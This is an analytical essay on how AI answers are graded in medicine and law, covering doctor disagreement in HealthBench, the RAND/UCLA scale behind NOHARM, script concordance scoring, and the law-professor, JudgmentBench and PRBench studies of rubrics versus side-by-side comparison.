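The pathologists' 75.3% agreement isn't equivalent to the 77.5% in HealthBench. The pathologists chose among four categories, so they would match by chance less than 30% of the time, compared with about 65% in HealthBench. The biopsy study also included far more atypia than pathologists normally see. With the usual mix of cases, about 92% of diagnoses from a single slide would match the panel's, according to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*. OpenAI also chose difficult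 conversations for HealthBench, so doctors may disagree less about everyday health advice.

The most informative row is atypia, where pathologists agreed with themselves 53% of the time and with each other 43% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore appears even when one pathologist reads the same slide twice. A careful reader could classify a borderline slide differently on different days, so this needn't be carelessness. Borgohain and Mariathas use the 53% to suggest that occasion noise could make up 20–40% of HealthBench's residual. That estimate is speculative because it relies on atypia, the hardest category. For the other three, pathologists agreed with themselves at least 84% of the time.

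Discussion settles some of these disputes. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 breast pathologists from Britain and Ireland looked for atypia in ten difficult cases and were unanimous on two. After two meetings to discuss the cases, those who still took part were unanimous on four and split on six. Simple mistakes are unlikely to explain why experts still disagree after hearing each other's reasons.

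HealthBench has no such discussion to draw on, and two verdicts per case reveal very little about the profession. Its 22.5% disagreement rate could arise if about 13% of doctors dissented on every case, which occasional slips might explain. It could also arise if 45% of cases divided doctors evenly and the rest divided nobody, which would mean that nearly half of the cases had no agreed verdict. More doctors per case would distinguish the two patterns. Letting each doctor mark more than one verdict as reasonable, or rate care as uncertain, would help show why they differ.

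### What an LLM judge's score can mean

Disagreement among doctors also limits how well an LLM judge can score when its verdicts are compared with theirs. When two doctors disagree, the judge can match only one of them. This limit is often called the human agreement ceiling.

OpenAI measures its judge with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 for "not met" is high only if the judge finds most of the failures that doctors found and reports few others. A judge that called everything "met" would agree with 77% of the doctors' verdicts, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44. GPT-4.1, the judge OpenAI used, scored 0.709.

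Borgohain and Mariathas attribute that score largely to the ceiling, but their own figures suggest that the ceiling is higher. If two doctors graded each of 1,000 cases, they would disagree on 225. A judge that matched the doctors whenever they agreed would match all 1,550 verdicts on the other 775 cases and half of the 450 verdicts on the disputed ones. Its agreement would be 89%, and its macro F1 would be between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it ruled on the disputed cases. One doctor scored against another would get a macro F1 of about 0.68. These are rough figures that pool all the criteria, but they put GPT-4.1 near the level of a single doctor and well below the ceiling, so some of its shortfall is probably its own error.

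Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting results separately for cases where doctors agree and cases where they don't. Contradicting two doctors who agree is stronger evidence that a judge is wrong than siding with one of two who disagree. But two doctors will agree by chance half the time on a question that divides the profession evenly, and they can share a mistake, as the experts and the fact-checker did in DeepFact.

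How a judge rules on split cases also affects the scores of the models it grades. Two judges could both match the doctors whenever the doctors agree with each other, but one could rule "met" on every split case and the other "not met". Both would agree with 89% of the doctors' verdicts, but the first would report that answers fail about 12% of the time and the second about 34%.

Real judges may differ in a similar way. Inspect Evals graded OpenAI's o1 model on the consensus criteria with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found an error rate of 20%, compared with 8% in OpenAI's original results. The rerun covered only 250 conversations, but the gap is too large to be sampling error alone. Other things besides the judge may also have changed. Inspect Evals had kept GPT-4o-mini because two newer models did not differ significantly from it in agreement with doctors. A developer who checked only that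 agreement would not know how strict the judge was in cases where doctors disagreed with each other.

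## NOHARM: a rating scale with a place for uncertain care

HealthBench's doctors had no way to record that the arguments for and against a piece of care were closely balanced. In the 1980s, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a scale with a middle rating for such care, to measure how often patients had procedures they didn't need and how often they missed ones they did. NOHARM, a benchmark of AI medical advice, adapted that scale.

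### How a RAND/UCLA panel rates care

Doctors often have no trial that matches the patient in front of them. In *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) explain how to use a panel's judgment in such cases. The organisers send the panel, often nine doctors, a review of the research and a long list of patient descriptions. One description is of a patient with severe angina despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries, a weakened heart, a very positive stress test and a low to moderate risk from surgery.

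Every panellist rates the procedure from 1 to 9 for each description, where 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the expected benefits and 9 means the reverse. Panellists ignore cost and picture an average doctor in an average hospital, so someone whose local surgeons are worse than average shouldn't rate surgery lower for that reason.

The raters first work alone, at home. Then they meet for a day or two, look at the spread of ratings, discuss their differences and rate again. Nobody presses them to agree. The meeting is meant to separate real disagreements from differences caused by tiredness or misunderstanding.

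Sometimes the panellists turn out to have been picturing different patients. One panel on heart procedures had a single category for patients whose stress tests were negative or inconclusive, and its members decided that these were two kinds of patient. On the manual's sample rating sheet, the procedure gets a 7 after an inconclusive test and a 6 after a negative one. This kind of uncertainty is reducible because the panel can remove it by rewriting the question.

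The median of the final ratings puts the procedure into one of three bands for that patient:

- **Appropriate:** a median of 7 to 9, without disagreement
- **Uncertain:** a median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement
- **Inappropriate:** a median of 1 to 3, without disagreement

On a nine-member panel, "disagreement" usually means that at least three members give a rating from 1 to 3 and at least three give a rating from 7 to 9. The minimum at each end rises to four for panels of 11 to 13 and five for panels of 14 to 16.

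### What "uncertain" covers

Here is how the rules would classify four invented panels.

| Nine ratings | Median | Disagreement | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | No | Uncertain |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 5 | Yes | Uncertain |
| 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | Yes | Uncertain |
| 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | No | Appropriate |

So the label covers both a panel that agrees the case is balanced and a panel that is split. Even the first row is ambiguous, because the manual lets a rater use 5 either for harms and benefits that are about equal or for a patient the rater can't judge.

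This difference matters for grading advice. An AI system that tells the first patient that having the procedure is about as good as not having it may be giving the panel's view. If it told the second patient the same thing, at most one of the nine doctors would agree. Four of them think the procedure would do more harm than good and four think the opposite, so better advice would say that doctors disagree and explain why.

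A developer who keeps the ratings can recover this distinction from them. Some later scales include it in their labels. One from Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, has separate categories for "may be appropriate" and "may be appropriate (with disagreement)". The second applies when most committee members' ratings depart from the median.

Whether a minority view counts as reasonable can also depend on how disagreement is defined. The manual offers a newer definition that works for panels of any size. Under this definition, a panel disagrees if the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles of its ratings is wider than 2.35 + 1.5 × A, where A is the distance from the middle of that range to 5.

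In one of the manual's examples, eight of 12 panellists rate a procedure between 1 and 3 and the other four rate it 7 or 8. Under the older rule, this counts as disagreement, so the procedure is classified as uncertain. Under the newer rule, the range runs from 2.3 to 5.8, a width of 3.5. Its middle is 4.05, so A is 0.95 and the threshold is about 3.78. The range is narrower than the threshold, so there is no disagreement, and the median of 3 makes the procedure inappropriate.

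Fitch and colleagues think the newer rule usually gives the more sensible answer. That may well be true for measuring how a health system uses a procedure. But a grader who applied the rule to advice would mark as wrong a recommendation that a third of the panel would have made.

### Building a rubric out of possible actions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) applied the scale to AI in *First, do NOHARM*. NOHARM stands for "Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine", and the version they released in 2026 has 1,100 tasks. The tasks are based on 100 real cases, ten from each of ten specialties, in which a primary care doctor at Stanford wrote to a specialist for advice. The team altered details to protect the patients. Each case has ten variants, with changes that specialists considered irrelevant to the right advice.

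To write the rubrics, the team asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations for each case. Physicians and models merged the resulting 17,278 options into 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three physicians from a pool of 29 then rated each option without seeing each other's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. She wants to continue the treatment, and her next dose is in two weeks. The example of a stronger answer is to hold the dose, consult her oncologist and an allergy specialist, and allow the drug again only where intensive care is available. The example of a weaker answer is to go ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs, on the grounds of her wishes and the lack of alternatives.

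The two answers differ in more than how they weigh risk. The stronger one notes that guidance is to stop the drug after a reaction this severe, while the weaker one recommends giving it again before a specialist has seen her. Her wishes are a good reason to look for a safe way to continue, but they don't make the next infusion any safer.

Wu and colleagues changed what a high rating on the scale means. In the original method, "appropriate" means only that a procedure is worth doing. In a separate round, raters judge whether it is "necessary", meaning that it would be improper not to offer it, and the manual suggests that most appropriate endoscopies may not be necessary. In NOHARM, an answer should recommend every option rated 7 or more, and leaving one out is an error of omission. Recommending an option rated 3 or less is an error of commission.

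The distance from 5 also gives the severity of the harm: mild for a 3 or 7, moderate for a 2 or 8, and severe for a 1 or 9. One number therefore records both whether an action is right and how much it matters. A doctor who is certain that a small benefit outweighs a tiny risk might give a 9 on the original scale but should give a 7 on this one, so the rating no longer shows how certain the doctor was.

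### Scoring one case

An LLM judge picks out the actions that an answer recommends and matches them to the rubric, and a second model reviews the matches. Mild harms have a weight of 1, moderate harms 8 and severe harms 24. Uncertain options have a weight of one third. The main score combines two fractions:

Precision = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all the rubric's actions recommended

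Recall = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all the appropriate actions in the rubric

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when an answer recommends harmful things, and recall falls when it leaves out useful ones. F1 is high only if both are.

Take a woman with a simple urinary infection. The weights in the last column are NOHARM's, but the ratings are invented for illustration.

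| Option | Rating | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe a first-line antibiotic | 9 | Severe harm if omitted | 24 |
| Test and culture the urine | 8 | Moderate harm if omitted | 8 |
| Explain when to come back | 7 | Mild harm if omitted | 1 |
| Book a routine visit in two weeks | 5 | Uncertain | 1/3 |
| Prescribe opioids for the pain | 2 | Moderate harm if done | 8 |

An answer that recommends the first three and nothing else scores 1. Other answers would score as follows.

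| Change to that answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the routine visit | 0.990 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Adds the opioids | 0.805 | 1 | 0.892 |
| Leaves out the antibiotic | 1 | 0.273 | 0.429 |

The first row uses the literal definition of precision. The answer recommends the visit, but the experts didn't rate it appropriate, so the score drops slightly. Ten such uncertain options would lower it by nearly five points out of 100. Wu and colleagues say that many wasteful actions end up in the uncertain band. A small penalty suits waste better than it suits a close call between two good options, but the scoring doesn't separate them.

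The weights are also a judgment. The team chose 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of models stayed stable when they changed the weights slightly, not because anyone had established that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A stable ranking helps compare models, but it doesn't show how many minor errors a patient should accept to avoid one serious one.

### Equivalent alternatives

Suppose the rubric listed two first-line antibiotics separately, each rated 9. An answer that prescribed only one would appear to omit the other, and its recall would drop from 1 to 0.58. It would have to prescribe both to get full recall.

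NOHARM lets the experts mark options as equivalent alternatives. Two doctors who would choose different antibiotics can then give both drugs the same grade. This works better than averaging their preferences, which would give both drugs a middling grade that neither doctor intended. The experts can also mark one option as depending on another or ruling it out.

The links help only if someone has thought of the alternative. Specialists made minor changes to 61% of the cases before approving them, sometimes to add another acceptable treatment, so the first draft of a rubric can easily miss one. Wu and colleagues also concede that the links are simpler than how real treatments interact.

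Partial credit is less precise. An answer that names the right drug but a different dose or duration gets half credit. Competent doctors may disagree with each other about giving an antibiotic for five days instead of seven, but a dose ten times too high is a factual mistake. Both answers could get half credit unless the rubric lists the wrong dose as a separate harmful option.

### When one rater can change the grade

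NOHARM counts a harm as severe only if all three raters call it severe. Otherwise the grade drops by one tier. If the antibiotic's ratings were 9, 9 and 8, leaving it out would be a moderate omission with a weight of 8. The answer without the antibiotic would then score 0.69 instead of 0.43, and the count of severe harms would fall by one.

Wu and colleagues adopted this rule because judgments of severe harm are noisy and carry the most weight. It stops one alarmed rater from getting an error graded severe, but it also lets one complacent rater block that grade. The lone rater is sometimes right, as Fazelpour and Fleisher's example of the overlooked privacy risk shows. The headline rate is therefore cautious, since it counts only dangers that three doctors independently recognised. When a harm is graded moderate, all three doctors may have thought it moderate, or two may have thought it severe.

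The raters also never met. In the original method, raters discuss their ratings and vote again, which separates mistakes from real disagreements. NOHARM has no such step after the ratings, so a low rating stands even if the doctor who gave it misread the option.

Earlier, the team had applied a stricter filter to 149 candidate cases, keeping a case only if every reviewing specialist independently approved both the case and its recommendations. Some of the 49 excluded cases may have been dropped for other reasons, since each specialty had only ten places. A specialist might reject a case because its recommendations contained an error, and dropping it would improve the answer key. But a specialist might equally reject a case because they would have treated the patient differently. The filter removes both kinds of case, so NOHARM is better at detecting errors in fairly settled cases than at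 testing how a system advises a patient whose specialists would disagree.

The benchmark's figure of 95.5% agreement among raters covers only options rated appropriate or inappropriate, not those rated uncertain. If three doctors rated an option 1, 5 and 9, its median would be 5, so under the usual rule it would be classed as uncertain and excluded. The benchmark also counts ratings as agreeing if all three fall within two points of each other. Ratings of 6, 7 and 8 therefore agree, even though the doctor who gave the 6 thinks the action is optional and the one who gave the 8 thinks omitting it would do moderate harm.

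The LLM judge has an easier task than the raters. It decides only whether an answer recommended an antibiotic, for example, not whether an antibiotic is right. On 1,410 such labels, its average kappa with physicians was 0.80, and the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.78. HealthBench's doctors agreed with each other much less, though the two studies calculate kappa differently. Part of the gap is probably because NOHARM's specialists decide beforehand what good care is, leaving the judge a nearly factual question.

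### Most severe errors are omissions

Wu and colleagues' main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These figures describe what could happen if someone followed the advice as a complete plan, not how many patients it would injure.

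The team also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, and found the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Such an adviser can only err by omission, so the other 63% contain no action whose omission all three raters called severe. The worst model therefore looks worse than its 24.6% suggests. If about four fifths of its severe errors were omissions, it missed something vital in around 20 cases in 100, over half of the 37 where there was something vital to miss.

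Other evidence suggests that models differ greatly in what they leave out. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while four of the five other models averaged 0.2 or less.

Still, omissions are harder to classify as mistakes than harmful recommendations are. The judge often counts an action as missing even when the answer implies it. Many omissions concern counselling and follow-up, and Wu and colleagues think that neither the models nor general practitioners may treat covering everything as their job. General-purpose models did better when the team explicitly asked for complete advice, so some of their earlier omissions probably reflected a judgment about how much to include. That is a much weaker excuse for the severe omissions, because three doctors had agreed that leaving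 out those actions could do serious harm.

A randomised study raises the same issue with human advisers. Each of 101 American generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below many AI systems working alone. They exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with GPT-5.4 in the cases where they used it, and often left out appropriate recommendations it had given them.

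If the physicians had included everything GPT-5.4 suggested, their plans would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 actually did. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of unrealised potential, which is plausible for advice on unfamiliar specialist problems. But the rubric counts every appropriate action a physician leaves out as an error, whether she overlooked it or decided that the patient could do without it. Asking the physicians why they left out each suggestion would have helped distinguish oversights from deliberate choices.

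### Partial credit for minority opinions

NOHARM turns three ratings into one grade. Script concordance testing, which medical schools developed to examine reasoning under uncertainty, instead awards marks for each answer in proportion to how many panel members chose it. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes the usual design. A question gives a short case, an option the doctor is considering and a new piece of information. The examinee rates how the information affects the option on a scale from −2 to +2.

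In one of their cases, an elderly patient may have a blood clot in the lungs, and the doctor is considering a CT scan. The patient's kidneys have worked slightly poorly in the past, and the dye used in the scan could damage them. The examinee has to decide whether this makes the scan strongly contraindicated (−2), contraindicated (−1), neither more nor less indicated (0), indicated (+1) or strongly indicated (+2).

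The organisers have experienced doctors, ideally 15 or more for an important exam, answer the same questions alone. The credit for an answer is then:

Credit = panellists who chose that answer / panellists who chose the most popular answer

Fournier and colleagues give an example in which 15 panellists choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. An examinee earns 1 for −2, 2/15 (about 0.13) for −1 and 1/15 (about 0.07) for 0. The other two answers earn nothing. If a panel instead split eight to seven between two answers, those answers would earn 1 and 0.88, so an examinee would lose little by choosing the less popular one when experts disagree.

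The credit depends on how many experts chose the same answer, not on whether the answer is reasonable. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, says partial credit is for answers that "differ reasonably from the experts". But *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* makes explicit that an answer no expert chose earns zero under the formula, so even a well-argued one gets no credit.

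The formula also doesn't distinguish a minority opinion from a slip. Suppose the two panellists who chose −1 were right because they had read a new trial that the other 16 hadn't, and the one who chose 0 had misread the question. The right answer would earn 0.13, the slip would earn 0.07, and the outdated answer would earn full marks. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, acknowledges that its scores measure agreement with expert opinion and not with any outside standard.

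One panellist's mistake affects the scores more when the panel is small. *ER-Reason*, a test of AI reasoning in emergency medicine, uses three physicians because its questions require expertise and labour. If a panel of three used the ordinary formula and one member made a mistake, the wrong answer would earn half a mark. If all three chose different answers, each answer would earn full marks.

Test writers also filter the questions. Fournier and colleagues regard a moderate spread of answers as useful because it helps separate experienced doctors from beginners, but they treat a very wide spread as noise. That is sensible for an exam meant to rank people, but it tends to remove the most divisive questions, much as happened with NOHARM.

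The shape of the scale is also a problem. In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) reanalysed earlier results and found that examinees could greatly raise their scores by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have beaten most of those who used the scale as intended. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that nobody should recommend this way of scoring.

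For example, suppose two panellists choose −1, four choose 0, six choose +1 and three choose +2. An examinee who sees that the new information matters but overstates its importance by answering +2 earns 0.5, while one who ignores the information and answers 0 earns 0.67.

This complicates the main study of language models on such questions, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy et al., 2025), which gave four models 750 questions from ten sets of exams. GPT-4o scored highest (63.6%), ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8%), o1-preview (58.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4%). The models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but did not match senior residents or attending physicians. All four models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

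AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, a report on the published study, attributes the models' poor results to overconfidence. The models may well have been overconfident, but if that means choosing −2 and +2 too often, it is a habit that Lineberry and colleagues found lowers scores regardless of how well an examinee reasons. A model that learned only to avoid the ends of the scale could score higher on the same 750 questions without getting better at interpreting new information.

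## Legal answers: checklists against side-by-side comparison

Scores depend partly on how people use the scale. Pairwise comparison avoids this, and it also seems to suit law, where a good lawyer can often argue either side. Researchers have tried both comparisons and rubrics on legal work, but the evidence for comparison is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

### Sixteen professors choose the better answer

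For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 American law schools who all teach first-year contracts from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40, with 10 of each of four types. The professors could also label their own questions, for example as having a clear answer.

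| Type | Example | Labelled as having a clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a case or code | What happened in *Ever-Tite Roofing Corp. v. Green*? | 9 of 10 |
| Recall of doctrine | Does a counteroffer end the original offer? | 6 of 10 |
| Hypothetical | Can I withdraw a $10,000 prize for a swimming race when the swimmers are halfway? | 8 of 10 |
| Policy | Why can't someone making an offer decide that silence counts as acceptance? | 1 of 10 |

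Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written, spending about three minutes on each and usually doing no research. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons without knowing who had written the answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student. They couldn't declare a tie, even if the choice felt arbitrary.

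The models won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors. All sixteen judges chose the models more often than not, and the most successful professor won only about half the time. The professors wrote quickly and from memory, so this result applies to short answers like those given in office hours. A professor with a few hours and access to a library might do much better.

Salinas and colleagues chose law because quality there often depends on judgment. "Two opposing arguments can both be good," co-author Sarath Sanga said in Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*. But professors labelled only ten of the 40 questions as depending on a vague standard or on missing or conflicting authority. Even most of the hypotheticals had a clear answer. In one, a customer backs out of buying a $35,000 sports car, and the dealer pays $500 to list it again and resells it for $30,000. Under the usual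 rule, the dealer can recover the $5,000 difference plus the $500.

Gemini's win rate barely varied by question type, from 74.24% on hypotheticals to 77.17% on recall of cases and code. But the win rate doesn't show why an answer won. An answer might win on the sports car question because the other one got the sum wrong, and win on the silence question because the judge found its explanation more persuasive.

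### Did the professors share a standard?

If each professor had simply followed personal taste, a high win rate would say little about legal quality. To test this, Salinas and colleagues looked at pairs of answers, one by Gemini and one by a professor, that at least two judges had seen. Suppose K judges saw a pair and c of them chose Gemini. The share of pairs of judges who agreed is:

Observed agreement = 1 − 2c(K − c) / (K(K − 1))

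They compared this with a minimum, which they describe as the agreement to expect if the judges shared a liking for the model's answers and nothing else:

Minimum agreement = |1 − 2c/K|

Observed agreement averaged about 0.77 for policy questions, 0.68 for recall of cases and code, and 0.65 for the other two types of question. Agreement was generally well above the minimum, and Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors were applying a common standard.

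The comparison with the minimum can't support that conclusion. Here is what the two formulas give for six judges.

| Split | Observed agreement | Minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 to 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 3 to 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

Observed agreement cannot fall below the minimum. Worse, the gap between the two is zero when the judges are unanimous and largest when they split evenly, so a large gap is, if anything, a sign that they disagreed.

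A better baseline is the agreement that independent votes would produce. If judges each chose Gemini 75.92% of the time, its overall win rate, regardless of what the answers said, two judges would agree 0.7592² + 0.2408² = 63% of the time. Using Gemini's win rate for each question type gives between 62% and 65%. The professors agreed only about three percentage points more often than this baseline on recall of cases and on hypotheticals. On policy questions they agreed at least 12 points more often, which is much better evidence of a shared standard, although it comes from only ten questions.

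The professors agreed most on the questions with the fewest clear answers. This was possible because they were comparing the quality of the answers, not voting on policy. Two professors could disagree about whether the law should enforce a change to a contract when one side gets nothing in return, and still agree about which answer explains the arguments better. Judges were also more likely to choose a professor's answer over a model's if other judges had rated that professor highly, which suggests that they shared a standard of quality.

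Some of the agreement could come from a shared preference for a certain style. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling the models to write 50 to 108 words, the usual range for the professors, or up to 155 if the question needed it. They also measured seven surface features of each answer. Longer answers won more often, while answers that scored as more readable or used more questions and other teaching devices won less often. The models still won more than these features predicted, so content probably mattered too. But the features are crude. A readability formula counts words and syllables, so it would miss the difference between a well-ordered explanation and a muddled one with equally short sentences.

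Even if the judges did share a standard, that wouldn't show that the answers they preferred were correct. All sixteen teach from the same casebook, which three of the paper's co-authors wrote, so they could share its omissions. They also volunteered from a pool of sixty, and the highest-ranked schools were overrepresented among them.

### Where an error could show up

The judges' only separate way to report a problem was to flag an answer as so poor that it would harm a student's learning. The harm rate was 3.53% for the models and 12.06% for the professors, with individual professors ranging from 1.00% to 39.75%.

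These rates are averages of the share of judges who flagged each answer. A rate of 12% could mean that every judge flagged about one answer in eight, or that about one judge in eight flagged every answer. The flags also don't correspond exactly to mistakes, since a judge could flag a correct but confusing answer and might not flag a small misstatement of the law. Judges could explain their choices in a comment box, but the researchers asked them to use it sparingly to save time.

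Otherwise, an error counted only if it changed which answer the judge preferred. Professors were told to consider clarity, accuracy and usefulness but ultimately to follow their overall judgment. Salinas and colleagues later ranked more models with an LLM judge, Llama 4 Maverick, and told it to weigh those three qualities about equally unless one was clearly decisive. Under either instruction, an answer that misstated a rule could win by being clearer.

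The LLM judge agreed with the majority of the other professors about as often as the most typical professor did. But this check excluded the roughly 14% of pairs on which the other professors tied or none of them had voted. It therefore shows little about how the judge chooses when professors are divided, and nothing about whether it detects errors that the majority missed.

The researchers could have counted errors directly. The professors who wrote the questions also wrote model answers, which the researchers used to set the length of the AI answers but not for grading. For the 24 questions with a clear answer, a grader could have compared each response with the model answer and recorded any mistakes separately. Someone would have had to check the model answers first, since the professors wrote them quickly too.

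### JudgmentBench: the same lawyers use both methods

For JudgmentBench, released in May 2026, Yang and colleagues had 51 practising lawyers grade legal answers using both rubrics and pairwise comparison. The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience, and the 30 tasks resemble work that large firms bill for, such as rewriting an indemnity clause in a client's favour or drafting questions for potential jurors. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments.

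To test a grading method, you need to know which outputs are better without relying on the methods being tested. Yang and colleagues tried to produce outputs that differed in quality by design. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do every task at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, and used the requested level as the ground truth. On each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with an expert's rubric or compared them two at a time.

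| Result | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where "excellent" work came out above "intermediate" | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

(The rank correlation for a task is 1 if the method puts the three levels in the intended order, 0.5 if it swaps two neighbours, and −1 if it reverses them.)

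The correlation of 0.908 overstates how well individual lawyers could tell the levels apart. A single lawyer preferred the higher level only two times in three. But about 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task, and if 17 people are each right 67% of the time, independently, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Adding more graders doesn't help a rubric in the same way, because if its criteria give "good" and "excellent" work the same points, averaging over more lawyers won't separate them.

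The lawyers spent about 242 hours in all. Many of them worked without pay, but Yang and colleagues value the time at $48,500. In May, they had valued it at about $242,000, or roughly $1,000 an hour. The time per judgment matters more to a developer on a budget, and a comparison took about 40% as long as a rubric score.

Eight LLM judges also followed the intended order more often when comparing outputs than when using the rubrics. For the lawyers and four of the models, the table gives the share of judgments that favoured the higher level.

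| Judge | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

An earlier Claude model wrote all the outputs, so Claude Opus 4.8 may simply be good at recognising what a closely related model does when asked for excellent work. The results therefore don't show that it is a better judge of legal work than the lawyers.

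### The longer answer was nearly always the "better" one

A judge that always picked the longer document would have beaten all the others, because the output from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons.

To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. They kept each "excellent" output and generated a new version of the weaker one that reversed the difference in length. If the excellent output had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 1,800. The share of lawyers' choices that went to the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

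Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length by assuming that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it:

- Effect of length = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points
- Effect of everything else = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points

On this estimate, length accounts for about two thirds of the preference for excellent work, and excellent outputs would win about 57% of comparisons against rivals of equal length. That isn't far above the rubrics' 54.2%, though the two figures come from different sets of outputs, and length may have helped the rubric scores too. The estimate is also uncertain, and the share of the preference that length doesn't explain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

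Longer legal work can be better because it covers more, and the rewritten rivals may have gained substance as well as length. Still, these results make it hard to know what the lawyers based their preferences on. Lawyers with 20 or more years in practice followed the intended order least, choosing the higher level 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this may be chance, but senior lawyers may also have less patience for long memos. That would be a difference of judgment, but it would be scored as a failure to recognize quality.

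### A rubric can "fail" by finding errors

The rubrics in JudgmentBench give points for useful content and deduct them for faults such as invented or irrelevant material. When GPT-5.4 applied them, excellent outputs earned more positive points than intermediate ones, 10.3 on average against 9.4, but they also lost more, 3.0 against 1.9, and so finished slightly behind. Without the deductions, excellent outputs scored higher than intermediate ones on 25 of the 30 tasks, up from 11.

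The deductions made the rubric worse by the study's measure, but a longer memo has more room for mistakes. If the excellent outputs did contain more invented or irrelevant material, GPT-5.4 was right to deduct points, and the people and models who preferred those outputs had overlooked the faults. Nobody checked the outputs for errors independently, so we can't tell whether it was. But removing the lawyers' own deductions hardly changed their rankings, which may mean that GPT-5.4 was finding faults that weren't there.

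Another weakness was that the rubrics often gave the same points to outputs from different levels. This happened in about 75% of Yang and colleagues' criterion-by-criterion comparisons. Most of the criteria they sampled concerned the six qualities, above all completeness. A criterion such as "identifies the change-of-control clause" can show whether a memo missed the clause, but not which of two memos that found it explains it better.

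Unlike a checklist, a side-by-side comparison can capture overall quality, but it doesn't record specific errors. Suppose one memo on the tenant's lease argues carefully for paying the fee but gives the notice period as 30 days, while another correctly gives it as 60 days but spends only one sentence recommending a sublet. A lawyer who prefers the first memo may be right that it is better overall, and she may have noticed the mistake and thought it easy to fix. Her vote would show only which memo she preferred, not why or whether she noticed the mistake. Collecting more votes would make the ranking more reliable but wouldn't supply that information.

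### PRBench and the case for rubrics

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of legal and financial rubrics. It comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. For the benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points. Legal tasks have a median of 17 criteria. *PRBench* scores answers much as HealthBench does.

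Each criterion belongs to a category with its own score. "Legal accuracy" covers whether an answer's statements of the law are applicable, correct and complete. "Handling uncertainty" covers whether the answer contains stated assumptions, questions about missing facts, or an explanation of how the law would apply to different versions of the facts. A developer can therefore see whether a model states the law accurately but tends to guess at the client's circumstances, or the reverse. Smaller groups of criteria allow finer comparisons. On one group about international corporate tax, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16.

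The definition of handling uncertainty covers reducible uncertainty about the facts but doesn't mention questions on which courts conflict or good lawyers disagree. A rubric writer has to put such questions under another category, and may end up counting only one side's answer as accurate.

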